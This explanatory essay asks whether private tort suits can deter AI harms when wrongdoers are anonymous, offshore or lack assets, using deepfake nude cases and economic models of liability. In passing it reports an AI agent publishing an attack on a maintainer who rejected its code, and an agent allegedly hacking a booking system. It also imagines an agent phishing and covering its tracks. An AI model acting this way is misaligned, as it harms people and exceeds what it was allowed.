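# Can private lawsuits deter AI harms when wrongdoers are anonymous or cannot pay?

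## Why private lawsuits are expected to prevent harm

Tort law lets people who have been harmed sue whoever wrongfully caused the harm. Its most visible purpose is to make wrongdoers pay, but lawmakers and economists also expect it to prevent harm, because a business that will have to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid causing them. This assumes that victims can find the wrongdoer and collect the money. When the harm is done through artificial intelligence (AI), they often cannot, because the person responsible may be anonymous, live abroad, or have assets worth far less than the damage.

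A New Jersey teenager alleges in a lawsuit that in 2023 a male classmate ran one of her Instagram photos through ClothOff, an app that turns pictures of clothed people into fake nudes. Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* and the radio station New Jersey 101.5 report that the company behind the app is registered in the British Virgin Islands and that the two people she names as its operators apparently live in Minsk. Could she usefully sue the boy, the company, or another business that hosted or advertised the app? Would winning stop another boy from doing the same to another girl?

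### Tort claims and private rights of action

A tort is an act or omission that causes a harm the law recognises, to a person or property. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), state judges in the United States built most of the rules case by case, and legislatures have since added to them. The usual remedy is money. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to another person's property may owe the owner that amount and, in exceptional cases, punitive damages, a further sum meant to punish.

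Tort law covers everyone by default, so a victim can sue without a special AI statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that companies building the most capable AI models already owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone their systems foreseeably endanger. The victim does not have to be a customer. Courts once limited most claims over defective products to people who had a contract with the seller, but the early twentieth-century case *MacPherson v. Buick* broke that limit, as an essay in Lawfare recounts. The New Jersey girl never signed up to ClothOff, but that alone does not defeat a negligence claim.

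A private right of action lets an injured person, and not only a government body, sue over a violation of the law. The right matters most when a legislature creates a new duty by statute, because without it only officials can enforce that duty, and AARP's *Private Enforcement of Legal Rights* warns that they may lack the will or the money. Legislators can grant the right expressly, as the DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill, would for people depicted in sexual deepfakes. A court can also read the right into a statute that does not mention it, as IAPP's *Private Rights of Action in US Privacy Legislation* explains. A victim without this right may still have an ordinary tort claim, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the breach of a protective statute as powerful evidence of negligence.

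Negligence is the more common standard. The victim must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that she suffered a legally recognised injury, and that the breach caused the injury in a reasonably direct way. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to a few activities, such as storing explosives, and a version of it to sellers of defective products. Whether software counts as a product is still unsettled.

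### How expected damages buy care

Private lawsuits are expected to prevent harm because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they are expected to prevent. Suppose a company is about to release an image tool that, without safeguards, has a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 million of harm, an expected cost of $1 million. A $300,000 filter would cut the chance to one in fifty, reducing the expected cost to $200,000. Another $400,000 of testing would halve the chance again but save only $100,000. If the company must pay for whatever harm occurs, it will buy the filter and skip the testing, because its expected total cost is then $500,000, compared with $1 million with no precautions and $800,000 with both. This is also the lowest total cost for society, and no official has to work out the right level of care.

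Shavell (2005) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence leads to the same level of care if courts set the standard correctly. A company would face the full $1 million of expected damages without the filter and owe nothing with it, so it buys the filter.

The two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to release the tool at all. Suppose the release is worth $400,000 to the company. Under negligence, the company spends $300,000 on the filter, keeps $100,000, and leaves strangers to bear the remaining $200,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for that harm, bringing its total costs to $500,000, so it would not release the tool. Shavell makes the same point about any behavior a court cannot easily observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Courts cannot enforce a standard for such behavior under negligence, but strict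 liability still gives the driver a reason to check.

The difference between negligence and strict liability is at the centre of the dispute over AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who helped to draft a strict liability bill in Rhode Island, expects courts to ask a narrow question in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, judges ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip justified the risk of driving a heavy SUV. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) predicts that courts will likewise ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, not whether anyone should have built the system yet. Van der Merwe and colleagues also see the opposite danger. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for all the harm its models do but receive only part of the benefit, so it might drop work that society would want. Weil thinks such fears are overstated,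 since the rewards of AI would remain large.

Weil's argument is strongest where the victim does not use the product. Users who get hurt can complain or switch to a competitor, but a girl whose classmate uploads her photograph is not a customer, and the classmate who paid got what he wanted. Without liability or some other outside pressure, the company earns nothing by protecting her. Weil adds that legislators need not agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, because damages grow with the harm that occurs. Deterrence still depends on the company's own estimate of the risk, though. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the firms most eager to release their models may be the ones that most underrate the risks, and a firm that sees no danger will not spend money to avoid liability.

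### From an injury to a safer product

The expectation that lawsuits prevent harm assumes that the company that causes harm will pay for it. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to its cause. The victim has to name a defendant and deliver the court papers to it in the way the law requires. The claim has to be worth what it costs to bring, the court has to find the defendant liable, and the defendant has to pay. Lawsuits then deter others in the same position only if they expect the same treatment.

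People cannot sue over an injury they never learn about, and a warning may not lead to action. Families of students at Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania allege that the school received an anonymous tip in November 2023 that a student was making nude images of classmates with AI, and did not properly investigate. They say two boys made about 350 images of at least 59 girls and continued until at least May 2024. The court has made no findings, and the families' filing does not include a response from the school, according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026).

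Tracing the cause can be even harder. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system. The difficulty of seeing how a model works internally is probably a smaller obstacle than people assume. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, argues that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data.

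The Pennsylvania case also shows that a plaintiff can know one wrongdoer and not another. The families identified the two boys, who according to the complaint pleaded guilty to 59 felony counts, but could not identify the companies behind the image generators. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reported that the AI companies were unnamed when the families first sued in June 2026. Five months later, the second amended complaint still listed them as "John Doe AI Companies 1-10".

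Some victims who could name a defendant may still not sue, because an individual claim can cost more than any remedy would bring. Class actions, which combine many similar claims in one suit, exist partly for that reason.

Victims who do reach court may still lose. A defendant is normally liable in negligence only for injuries it could have foreseen, and courts have disagreed about how far a product's maker is liable when a third person misuses it. Some have protected gun manufacturers even against claims over foreseeable misuse. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, add another gap in liability. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and covers its tracks. The user took reasonable care, and the victims may be unable to prove which precaution the developer should have taken, so perhaps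 nobody is liable. Strict liability would close the gap, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence suits can still push companies towards stronger testing, as they have in computer security.

A plaintiff who wins can collect only up to the value of the defendant's assets and insurance. For the judgment to deter other companies, they must learn of it in time to change what they do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between the filing of a tort claim and a final judgment, and that the parties settle most viable claims before then, which leaves few rulings for others to learn from. But they add that the prospect of long litigation can itself frighten a company into being careful.

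The process can often fail even if each step usually succeeds. If each of the six steps from noticing the harm to collecting the money had an independent 80% chance of success, the wrongdoer would pay in only about a quarter of cases.

### Five settings

AI harms strain the chain at different points, and five kinds of situation cover most of the ground.

1. An anonymous person misuses a tool. Someone makes a sexual image of a real woman with a public image generator and posts it from an account that nobody can link to a name. Plaintiffs have begun to sue the toolmaker instead. A class action of January 2026 targets xAI over its chatbot Grok, which according to the complaint posted more than 4.4 million images to the platform X in nine days, 41% to 65% of them with sexualised content, the ABA Journal reports. Another suit, which gained new plaintiffs in July, accuses the same developer, now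 SpaceXAI, and Stability AI over sexual images of the plaintiffs as children, according to Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*.

2. A small or offshore company runs the tool and has little that a court could seize. ClothOff is the running example. It had over 3 million users in November 2024, but popularity does not put assets within reach of a judge in New Jersey.

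3. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, causes more harm than it is worth. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The victims would have no trouble finding this defendant. It might be very rich and still unable to cover the loss.

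4. An AI agent does the harm and nobody can identify its operator. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps to maintain the charting library Matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking him, an episode that Willison (2026) described at the time. It had searched his past work for signs of hypocrisy, and it was still active after the attack while no one claimed responsibility, as The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported. According to *Autonomous AI agent publishes reputational attack after code rejection* (2026), the operator later wrote to Shambaugh, anonymously, to say that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. An anonymous apology would not give him anyone to serve.

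5. Small harms fall on many people. In Australia a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. No sensible person hires a lawyer over a lost place in a gym class. A thousand such losses are a real cost all the same, and the company responsible may never hear of them in court.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. The victim of the boy who used ClothOff knew who he was, but other users of the offshore app will be anonymous to their victims.

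### Deterrence and compensation

Deterrence occurs when the prospect of a penalty leads people to take more care or not to act at all. Compensation repairs a victim's loss, as far as money can. A successful tort suit does both with the same payment, so the two are easy to confuse.

In Shavell's model, liability can deter harm without compensating victims. If injurers had to pay the state for the harm they cause and victims bore their own losses, both sides would take the right amount of care and engage in their activities to the right extent. No liability rule based on care alone can achieve this when both sides influence the risk, because a victim who expects full payment has less reason to avoid harm. Criminal fines can also deter without compensating victims. New Jersey, for example, now threatens people who make or share AI-generated sexual images without consent with prison and a fine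 of up to $30,000, which does not go to the person depicted.

Lawsuits can also compensate victims without deterring much harm. If Lancaster Country Day School pays the 13 students who are suing it, they will get some redress, and other schools may take anonymous tips more seriously, but the companies that made the image generators will have lost nothing. Wrongdoers would also lose nothing if a public fund paid the victims and never recovered the money from them.

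The New Jersey teenager's suit also asks for the ClothOff site and all its content to be removed from the internet. Such an order could prevent a great many images even if no money were paid, but it would do so by removing the tool, not by deterring people from running one. An operator planning a copy of the site would hold back only if he expected to lose something too.

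## How escape and lack of assets weaken the incentive to take care

Lawsuits deter an operator less than the law intends if nobody can trace it or if it has no assets worth seizing. Economists use the term "disappearing defendant" for a wrongdoer who escapes liability some or all of the time because victims cannot identify, reach or sue them. A wrongdoer who cannot pay the full damages a court could award is "judgment-proof". Escape and lack of assets can have quite different effects on how much a company spends on safety, even though victims may see little difference because they are undercompensated either way. A remedy for one problem can be useless against the other.

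### A company deciding how much to spend on safety

Suppose a strictly liable company runs a tool that might cause one large accident. It chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to make this total as small as possible:

x + a·p(x)·min(h, t)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident when the company spends x on care, h is the harm an accident would do, t is the company's assets, and a is the chance that victims succeed in holding it liable. The formula uses min(h, t), the smaller of the harm and the assets, because victims cannot collect more than the company has. When a is 1 and the company can pay for all the harm, the company's total cost becomes x + p(x)·h. This is also the cost to society, so the company chooses the level of care that is best for society.

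In this example, amounts are in millions of dollars, with h = 100 and p(x) = 0.10·e^(−x). With no care, the chance of an accident is 10%. The first million spent on care cuts it to 3.7% and the second to 1.4%, so each million reduces the chance by less than the one before.

The company minimizes its costs by spending on care until the last dollar saves it one dollar in expected damages. This happens when 0.10·e^(−x)·L = 1, where L = a·min(h, t) is the average amount an accident costs the company. Solving for x gives x = ln(L/10). A company that always pays in full has L = 100 and spends 2.30. A company with assets of 30 has L = 30, and a rich company that victims catch one time in five has L = 20. A company with assets of 30 that victims catch one time in five has L = 6. Its first dollar of care would save it only 60 cents, so it spends nothing.

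| The company's position | Care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always liable, can pay in full | 2.30 | 1.0% | 1.00 | 3.30 |
| Always liable, assets of 30 | 1.10 | 3.3% | 3.33 | 4.43 |
| Liable one time in five, can pay in full | 0.69 | 5.0% | 5.00 | 5.69 |
| Liable one time in five, assets of 30 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The company still has some reason to be careful if it might escape liability or if it lacks assets, but not if both are true. Expected harm is then ten times what it would be with the best level of care.

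*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account of the second row. An injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. Under strict liability, an injurer takes no care if his assets are below a certain level, and above it his care rises with his assets. In the example, a company worth less than $10 million would spend nothing to prevent a $100 million accident, even if victims were certain to catch it.

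Summers had reached part of this result in the *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), for injurers who are indifferent to risk and cannot buy insurance. Shavell added insurance, people who dislike risk, and the decision whether to engage in the activity. Both treated escaping a lawsuit and being unable to pay as one problem, and later authors used their two labels interchangeably.

### Where escape and lack of assets part ways

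Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish the effects of escape and lack of assets. Escape reduces average liability by the same proportion whatever the size of the harm, so a company that victims catch one time in five pays, on average, a fifth of the harm it does. Lack of assets caps liability, so the company pays in full up to the cap and nothing beyond it.

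In the example, a company with assets of 30 facing a harm of 100 takes as much care as a rich company that victims catch 30% of the time. The two match only because care in the example changes the odds of an accident but not its size, and because spending on care does not reduce what victims can seize.

The match also depends on there being only one size of accident, but most companies can cause both small and large harms. A company worth $30 million has a strong reason to prevent a $5 million accident and much less reason to spend on a measure that would matter only in a $5 billion one. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of a nuclear plant owner who might add an extra concrete shell around the reactor core, which would help only in a catastrophe whose damages far exceed the owner's net worth. For a frontier AI developer, this suggests that lawsuits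 could work tolerably well against everyday harms but fail against a computer worm that spreads to millions of machines. An anonymous operator has a weakened incentive to prevent either kind of harm.

#### Care that makes the harm smaller

Some precautions limit the damage from an accident without making it less likely. Lifeboats are the usual example, and for an image tool it might be a system that quickly finds and removes abusive pictures. Suppose now that the chance of an accident is fixed at 10% and care shrinks the harm, so that h(x) = 100·e^(−x). The arithmetic for society is the same as before, so the best level of care is still 2.30, which reduces the harm from 100 to 10.

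A company with assets of 30 now spends nothing on care. Full care would cost it 2.30 plus a 10% chance of paying 10, for an expected total of 3.30. With no care, it faces a 10% chance of losing all its assets, an expected loss of 3.00. Partial care is worse than either, because a company that spends a little and still causes more than 30 of harm loses all its assets anyway. The company's assets are three times the harm that would remain under full care, but it still does better by risking bankruptcy.

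In *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) proved that this all-or-nothing choice holds generally. If x* is the best level of care, the injurer takes it when his assets are at least h(x*) + x*/p, and otherwise takes none. In the example, the threshold is 33, so a company with assets of 34 takes full care. A company with the same assets that could only reduce the probability of an accident would spend 1.22 on care.

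In one example, a shipowner can buy navigation equipment, which prevents wrecks, and lifeboats, which save people after a wreck. If his assets are in a middle range, he may buy no lifeboats and spend too much on navigation, because without lifeboats a wreck would cost him everything he has. An AI company in a similar position might spend heavily on keeping a dangerous model from getting loose and nothing on ways to shut it down if it does.

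Escape alone does not produce this cliff. A rich company that victims catch one time in five spends 0.69 on shrinking the harm, the same amount it spent on preventing it. But escape makes the cliff worse for a company with limited assets. A one-in-five chance of liability raises the asset level below which the company does nothing from 33 to about 85, and a company above that level still spends only 0.69.

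#### Care that uses up the company's money

Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money, as when a driver watches the road. But companies mostly pay for safety with money, which victims can then no longer collect. Miceli and Segerson (2002), building on a 1990 article by Beard, explain in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* how this lowers the cost of care to the company. If a company that could not pay full damages spends one more dollar on care, it has one dollar less to lose in an accident. If the chance of an accident is p(x) when the company spends x on care, that dollar costs the company only 1 − p(x) on average, and the other p(x) comes out of the victims' expected compensation.

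The discount can be large enough to make a company take too much care. In the running example it has little effect, because the chance of an accident near the best level of care is 1%, which makes the discount about one cent per dollar. A company with assets of 30 still spends 1.10 on care. Companies with assets between about 101 and 102 overspend, by at most $10,000.

The effect is noticeable only when accidents are frequent. Suppose an operator that spends x on precautions has an accident with probability p(x) = 0.80·e^(−x), which is 80% if it spends nothing, and each accident does 2 of harm. The best level of spending, counting both precautions and expected harm, is 0.47. An operator with assets of 2.47 could spend that and still pay the victims in full, but it expects to lose less by spending 0.77, which leaves victims only 1.70 to collect.

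Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that escape can then be an improvement, because it reduces care while the discount increases it. If victims catch this operator nine times in ten, it spends 0.69, which is closer to the best level. At eight times in ten, however, it instead spends only 0.25 and keeps enough money to pay in full when caught. It would be rash to rely on the two defects cancelling out, especially since most AI operators who are hard to catch are caught much less often than that.

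### Raising the award to make up for escape

If a court holds a wrongdoer liable with probability a and awards damages D, his expected payment is a·D. For that to equal the harm h, D must be h/a, so someone held liable a quarter of the time should pay four times the harm. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) calls this the "multiplier principle". It goes back to Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century, and its modern form owes much to a 1968 article on crime by the economist Gary Becker.

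In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) apply the principle to court awards. They argue that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, regardless of how outrageous the conduct was. Under this test, a company that did something reckless in full view of its victims would pay ordinary damages, while a company that hid a lesser wrong would also pay punitive damages.

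The damages multiplier corrects for escape whichever kind of care is involved. Escape reduces every expected payment in proportion to the chance of being caught, so dividing damages by that chance restores the expected payment. In the running example, a company that victims catch one time in five would owe 500 for an accident that did 100 of harm. Its expected payment returns to 100 and its care to 2.30.

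But the fivefold award fully deters only a company that can pay 500. A company worth 250 would spend 1.61 on care. A company worth 100 could pay for all the harm it does, but it would spend 0.69 with or without the multiplier, because it already stood to lose everything it had. A company worth 30 would spend nothing in either case. Escape therefore weakens the threat of a lawsuit and also raises, from 100 to 500, the amount a company must own before damages can deter it fully. A multiplier seems most justified, but achieves least, against an offshore app that hides its operators and keeps little money in the company.

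Courts also have to know the chance of escape, but they see only the defendants who did not escape. If a court applies the fivefold award to a company that was always going to be found, that company will spend $3.91 million on care. The extra $1.61 million reduces expected harm by only $800,000. Frontier developers are easy to find, so a multiplier based on how often anonymous users escape would be too high for them. A multiplier could still make sense where victims seldom learn that a particular company's system was involved.

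Craswell questions whether the best penalty always equals the harm divided by the probability of punishment. Under some ways of setting penalties, the best penalty is lower than that, and under others it can be lower or higher. He also compares how much information the legal system needs for each approach. Getting that information is the practical difficulty with the multiplier.

Larger awards can partly offset the effect of limited assets when accidents vary in size. Suppose half of all accidents cause harm of 10 and half cause harm of 190, for an average of 100. A company with assets of 30 pays 10 for small accidents and 30 for large ones, or 20 on average, and spends 0.69 on care. If courts charged the average harm of 100 every time, the company would lose 30 in every accident and would spend 1.10 on care. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest favour average awards, combined with a negligence rule,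 when care affects only the odds of an accident. When care affects the size of the harm, they prefer awards that match the actual loss, because a company that paid the same amount for every accident would have no reason to limit the damage.

### Negligence when the company cannot pay in full

A company gains more from taking care under negligence than under strict liability. If it meets the negligence standard, it owes nothing, while under strict liability, care only makes it less likely to have to pay. Summers and Shavell both concluded that negligence therefore better preserves the incentive to take care when injurers have limited assets.

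In the example, a company with assets of 50 would spend only 1.61 on care under strict liability, leaving expected harm of 2. If courts instead used a negligence rule requiring care of 2.30, meeting the standard would cost the company 2.30, while falling short would cost at least 2.61 (1.61 in care plus 1.00 in expected damages). The company would therefore meet the standard, and expected harm would fall to 1.

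The lowest total cost for a careless company with assets t is ln(t/10) + 1, which reaches 2.30, the cost of full care, when t is about 36.8. Above that level, negligence leads the company to take full care, but strict liability does not do so until assets reach 100, the full amount of the harm. Below 36.8 the two rules give the same result, and a company with assets of 30 spends 1.10 on care under either.

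A negligence rule can also work when some wrongdoers escape. Under it, a rich company takes full care as long as victims would catch it at least 37% of the time. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, an award of 184 is enough to make it meet the standard, while strict liability would require an award of 500.

#### Harm that careful conduct would also have caused

These calculations assume that a company that falls short of the standard pays for every accident it has. In practice, a negligent defendant can often avoid paying by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. Lawyers call this issue cause in fact. In the previous section's image tool example, a filter would have cut the chance of harm from one in ten to one in fifty. Of every ten harms that occur without the filter, two would have happened even with it. If the company can show which two, it pays only for the other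 eight.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan found that negligence can lose its advantage over strict liability altogether if companies pay only for accidents that full care would have prevented. The company with assets of 50 has a 2% chance of an accident if it spends 1.61 on care. Full care would still leave a 1% chance, so the company pays for only half of its accidents. Its expected damages fall from 1.00 to 0.50, and its total cost falls from 2.61 to 2.11. That is less than the 2.30 it would cost to comply, so it stays negligent and spends 1.61, as it would under strict liability. The asset level at which a company starts to take full care rises from 36.8 back to 100.

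Escape has the same effect. A rich company that victims catch one time in five will spend 0.69 on care under negligence with a cause-in-fact defence, the same as under strict liability. Only the full fivefold award brings spending back to 2.30. If care uses up the company's money, negligence can do worse than strict liability. The company is less likely to owe damages under negligence, so it gains less by putting money into safety when it would otherwise lose that money to victims.

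The defence does not weaken the incentive to take care when care limits the size of the harm. Suppose a company with assets of 30 takes no care and causes 100 of harm, of which care would have prevented 90. It loses all 30 whether it owes 100 or 90. A 10% chance of losing 30 is an expected loss of 3.00, which exceeds the 2.30 cost of meeting the standard, so the company meets it, whereas under strict liability it took no care.

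How much the advantage of negligence shrinks in AI cases therefore depends on the precaution and on the evidence. Often nobody will be able to tell whether a particular image would have got past a filter that the company never built. A court that asks only whether the missing filter more likely than not caused the harm might hold the company liable for all ten images, which would preserve the advantage. If the company kept records good enough to test each image against a standard filter, it could use them to avoid liability for the two that the filter would have missed, though a company that skimped on safety may not have kept such records.

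### Whether to run the tool at all

Shavell's 1986 article shows that an injurer with too few assets is also too ready to launch a risky product, because it counts only the part of the harm that it expects to pay for. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility has only a hundred million dollars to lose, so it builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

The company with assets of $30 million that is always caught expects to spend $1.10 million on care and $1 million on damages. It will launch any tool that earns it more than $2.10 million, but the tool costs society $4.43 million. If the tool is worth $2.50 million, launching it makes society worse off by nearly $2 million, and the company should not have launched it even with the best care. The company that is both poor and hard to catch is far more dangerous, because its expected cost is only $600,000. It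 will launch a tool that earns it $700,000 and does $10 million of expected harm.

The previous section's case for strict liability was that it makes even a careful company count the harm that remains. That case weakens when the company cannot pay. A company with assets of 40 would launch a tool worth more than 2.30 under negligence and one worth more than 2.39 under strict liability, so strict liability barely changes which tools it launches. Under strict liability it also spends only 1.39 on care, which leaves expected harm at 2.5 instead of 1. For a company that can pay the full 100, the launch thresholds are 2.30 and 3.30, and strict liability does discourage tools that are not worth their risks. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest against companies that could cover the damage from their own assets or through mandatory insurance.

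### What the model takes for granted

The company in the example knows the odds of an accident, the chance of being caught and what a court would award, and it cares only about average outcomes. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan think this indifference to risk may fairly describe firms but not most individuals. Someone who dislikes risk will fear a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 more than a certain loss of $10,000. He may take more care than the model predicts, and an award smaller than h/a could be enough to deter him. But a teenager who uploads a classmate's photograph is unlikely to have estimated a or t, and if he assumes that nobody will catch him, a larger award will not affect him.

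In the model, courts also measure harm correctly. Shavell's 2002 work shows that if their estimates are right on average, an injurer who cannot foresee the size of the loss still has the right incentive. Errors that run in one direction are more serious. Courts struggle to put a figure on emotional distress and have not usually compensated it without a physical injury, yet distress is most of the harm in a fake nude. If a court recognises only a fifth of what the victim suffered, a solvent company has the same incentive as if she had a one-in-five chance of winning. It will spend 0.69 on care even if victims sue it every time.

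Under negligence, courts' mistakes about a company's conduct can affect how much care it takes. In another of Shavell's examples, an accident does 100 of harm. It happens 15% of the time with no care, 10% with moderate care at a cost of 3, and 9% with high care at a cost of 5. Moderate care has the lowest total of care costs and expected harm, and courts require it. Suppose courts misjudge the care taken by one level a third of the time and by two levels 5% of the time. A company that can pay in full will choose high care, because spending the extra 2 makes a mistaken finding of negligence less likely.

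Court errors have the opposite effect on a company with assets of 25. With accurate courts, it would have taken moderate care, which costs 3, because taking no care would cost 3.75 in expected damages. When courts make these errors, they may mistake its carelessness for care, so the expected damages from taking no care fall to about 2.3. The company now takes no care, because moderate care costs 3.8 once it includes the risk of losing its assets even after paying for precautions. Vague standards for AI safety could likewise make large developers too cautious and small ones not cautious enough.

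The example held the chance of being caught and the assets within reach fixed, but a company can work to lower both. A rich company that is always caught faces a total cost of $3.30 million. If it could arrange to be caught only one time in five, its cost would fall to $1.69 million, so it would pay up to $1.61 million to do so. Moving all but $30 million of its assets to a holding company would be worth up to $1.20 million. Larger awards make hiding more attractive, which is a reason to doubt that multipliers alone can deter defendants who choose how easy they are to find.

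The basic model unrealistically assumes that lawsuits cost nothing. Miceli and Segerson added trial costs for each side. A victim will not sue if the company's remaining assets, after it has paid its own lawyers, are worth less than the victim's legal costs. A company that poor takes no care and is never sued. A slightly richer company may spend on safety just to reduce its assets until it is not worth suing. In their model, a still richer company can take less care than the slightly richer one, because it can no longer avoid being sued.

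## When victims sue, and whether their suits change behaviour

Some companies are too poor to be worth suing. Victims also leave rich companies alone when the loss is small, and the same sum explains both. A victim who cares only about money will sue if

q × min(D, t) > c

where q is the chance of winning, D is the award, t is what the defendant has in assets and insurance, and c is the cost of bringing the case.

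Suppose an AI agent cancels a woman's hotel booking by mistake and she loses $500. She has an 80% chance of winning against the company that runs the agent, and a lawyer would cost her $5,000. She would recover $400 on average, so suing would leave her $4,600 worse off. Suppose instead that a swindler uses a cloned voice to take $1 million from a retired man and spends it all. The man would recover nothing even if he were certain to win. If the swindler still had $20,000, a $50,000 lawsuit would not be worth bringing, whether he had taken $1 million or $1 billion.

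Many American lawyers work for a share of the award, often a third. This spares the victim the risk, but the lawyer must then weigh the expected fee against the expense of the case. A lawyer who takes a third and expects to spend $50,000 on a case with an even chance of success needs a collectable award of more than $300,000. Some people sue at a loss because they are angry or because they want a court order as well as money. A New Jersey teenager who sued, for example, wants ClothOff taken offline.

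AI could also make small claims cheaper to bring. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) gives the example of Joe, whose airline cancels a $50 flight and will not refund him. A lawyer would charge $500, so he gives up or settles for very little. With a $10 AI adviser, suing would be worthwhile if his chance of winning were above 20%. But courts have penalised people without lawyers for legal arguments that a chatbot got wrong, so Joe would run that risk too. A cheap adviser also does not help against defendants with no money, such as many of the start-ups that sell this advice.

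### Too few suits and too many

Shavell pointed out in 1982 that a victim's reasons for suing differ from society's. The victim ignores what the suit will cost the defendant and the courts, which can lead to too many suits. She also ignores the care that other people take because they fear being sued, which can lead to too few.

In an example from Shavell's 2005 survey, an accident causing 100 in harm will happen unless the injurer spends 1 on a precaution, which cuts the chance to 1%. Suing costs the victim 200, so nobody sues, the injurer takes no precaution, and society loses 100. If victims sued anyway, the injurer would take the precaution, and the expected total cost, including lawsuits, would fall to 4.

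Victims may also sue when their suits prevent no accidents. Suppose an accident causes 1,000 in harm and has a 10% chance of happening, and the only available precaution costs 30 and cuts the chance to 9%. A suit costs the victim 300, the company 400 and the courts 100. Victims will sue, because 1,000 is more than 300, but the company will not take the precaution, because spending 30 would save it only 14 in expected damages and legal fees. The suits raise society's expected cost from 100 to 180.

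Shavell suspects that car accident suits, about half of all US tort litigation, may be largely wasteful because drivers already fear injury and prosecution. The waste could be large, since estimates put the liability system's administrative costs at a dollar or more for each dollar that victims receive. But some evidence suggests that liability does deter dangerous driving. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from every state for 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability, raised traffic deaths by about 6%.

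A government could subsidise useful suits and bar wasteful ones, but it would need to know how much care each kind of suit induces. Shavell's other recommendation is easier to carry out. A company that pays only for the harm pays too little, because its accident also cost the victim legal fees and took up the court's time. He would add those costs to the damages, or charge them as a fine so that victims have no reason to overspend on lawyers.

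There seem to be too few lawsuits over fake nudes. If a cheap filter would stop most of these images, a successful suit could protect thousands of girls, but the girl who sues pays the whole cost and gains only her own award.

### Private enforcement and its critics

The economists Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed handing most law enforcement to private parties. Anyone could investigate and prosecute an offence and keep the fine, but an enforcer who lost would pay the defendant's legal costs. The idea had a precedent in England, which relied on bounties for centuries before it had public prosecutors.

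Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that private enforcers would enforce the law too much. A court might charge 500 for a harm of 100 if victims catch the wrongdoer only one time in five, as explained in the previous section. A public agency can set that penalty and keep its budget small. Private enforcers who keep the 500 will spend up to 500 to catch each wrongdoer, so they will catch more than one in five, and the expected penalty will exceed the harm.

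That problem disappears if victims know who harmed them, as they usually do after a car crash or a broken contract. Landes and Posner think this helps to explain why the law leaves such cases to private suits. Burglars hide and seldom have money, so suing them is usually useless and the police pursue them instead. Posting a fake nude anonymously is a tort, but it resembles a burglary more than a car crash. Harm from a known developer's faulty product is much closer to the crash.

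American legislators have relied on private suits well beyond car crashes and contracts. Farhang, in *The Litigation State*, counts 1.65 million lawsuits enforcing federal laws over a decade, 97% of them brought by private parties. He argues that from the late 1960s, Congress, usually under Democratic control, often faced Republican presidents whom it did not trust to enforce its laws, so it gave private plaintiffs the right to sue and a financial reason to do so. His later article *Legislating for Litigation* reports that private suits under federal statutes, adjusted for population, rose tenfold between the late 1960s and the mid-1990s. Burbank and Farhang (2021) found in *A New (Republican) Litigation State* that Republicans have since adopted this approach too. Farhang found about 300 private rights of action in federal law, and scholars writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog,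 found more than 3,500 in state law.

Private suits also let legislators enforce a law without voting for a bigger agency, because the parties pay for most of the work, as Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer (2011) note in *Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States*. Victims and employees often know about violations that no inspector would find. Plaintiffs also don't answer to legislators, as agencies do. Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, cites research in which nuclear power companies that spent more on lobbying faced less enforcement by their regulator. Private plaintiffs can also develop methods that agencies later copy. They were the first to expose housing discrimination by sending pairs of "testers", one white and one from a minority, to apply for the same home.

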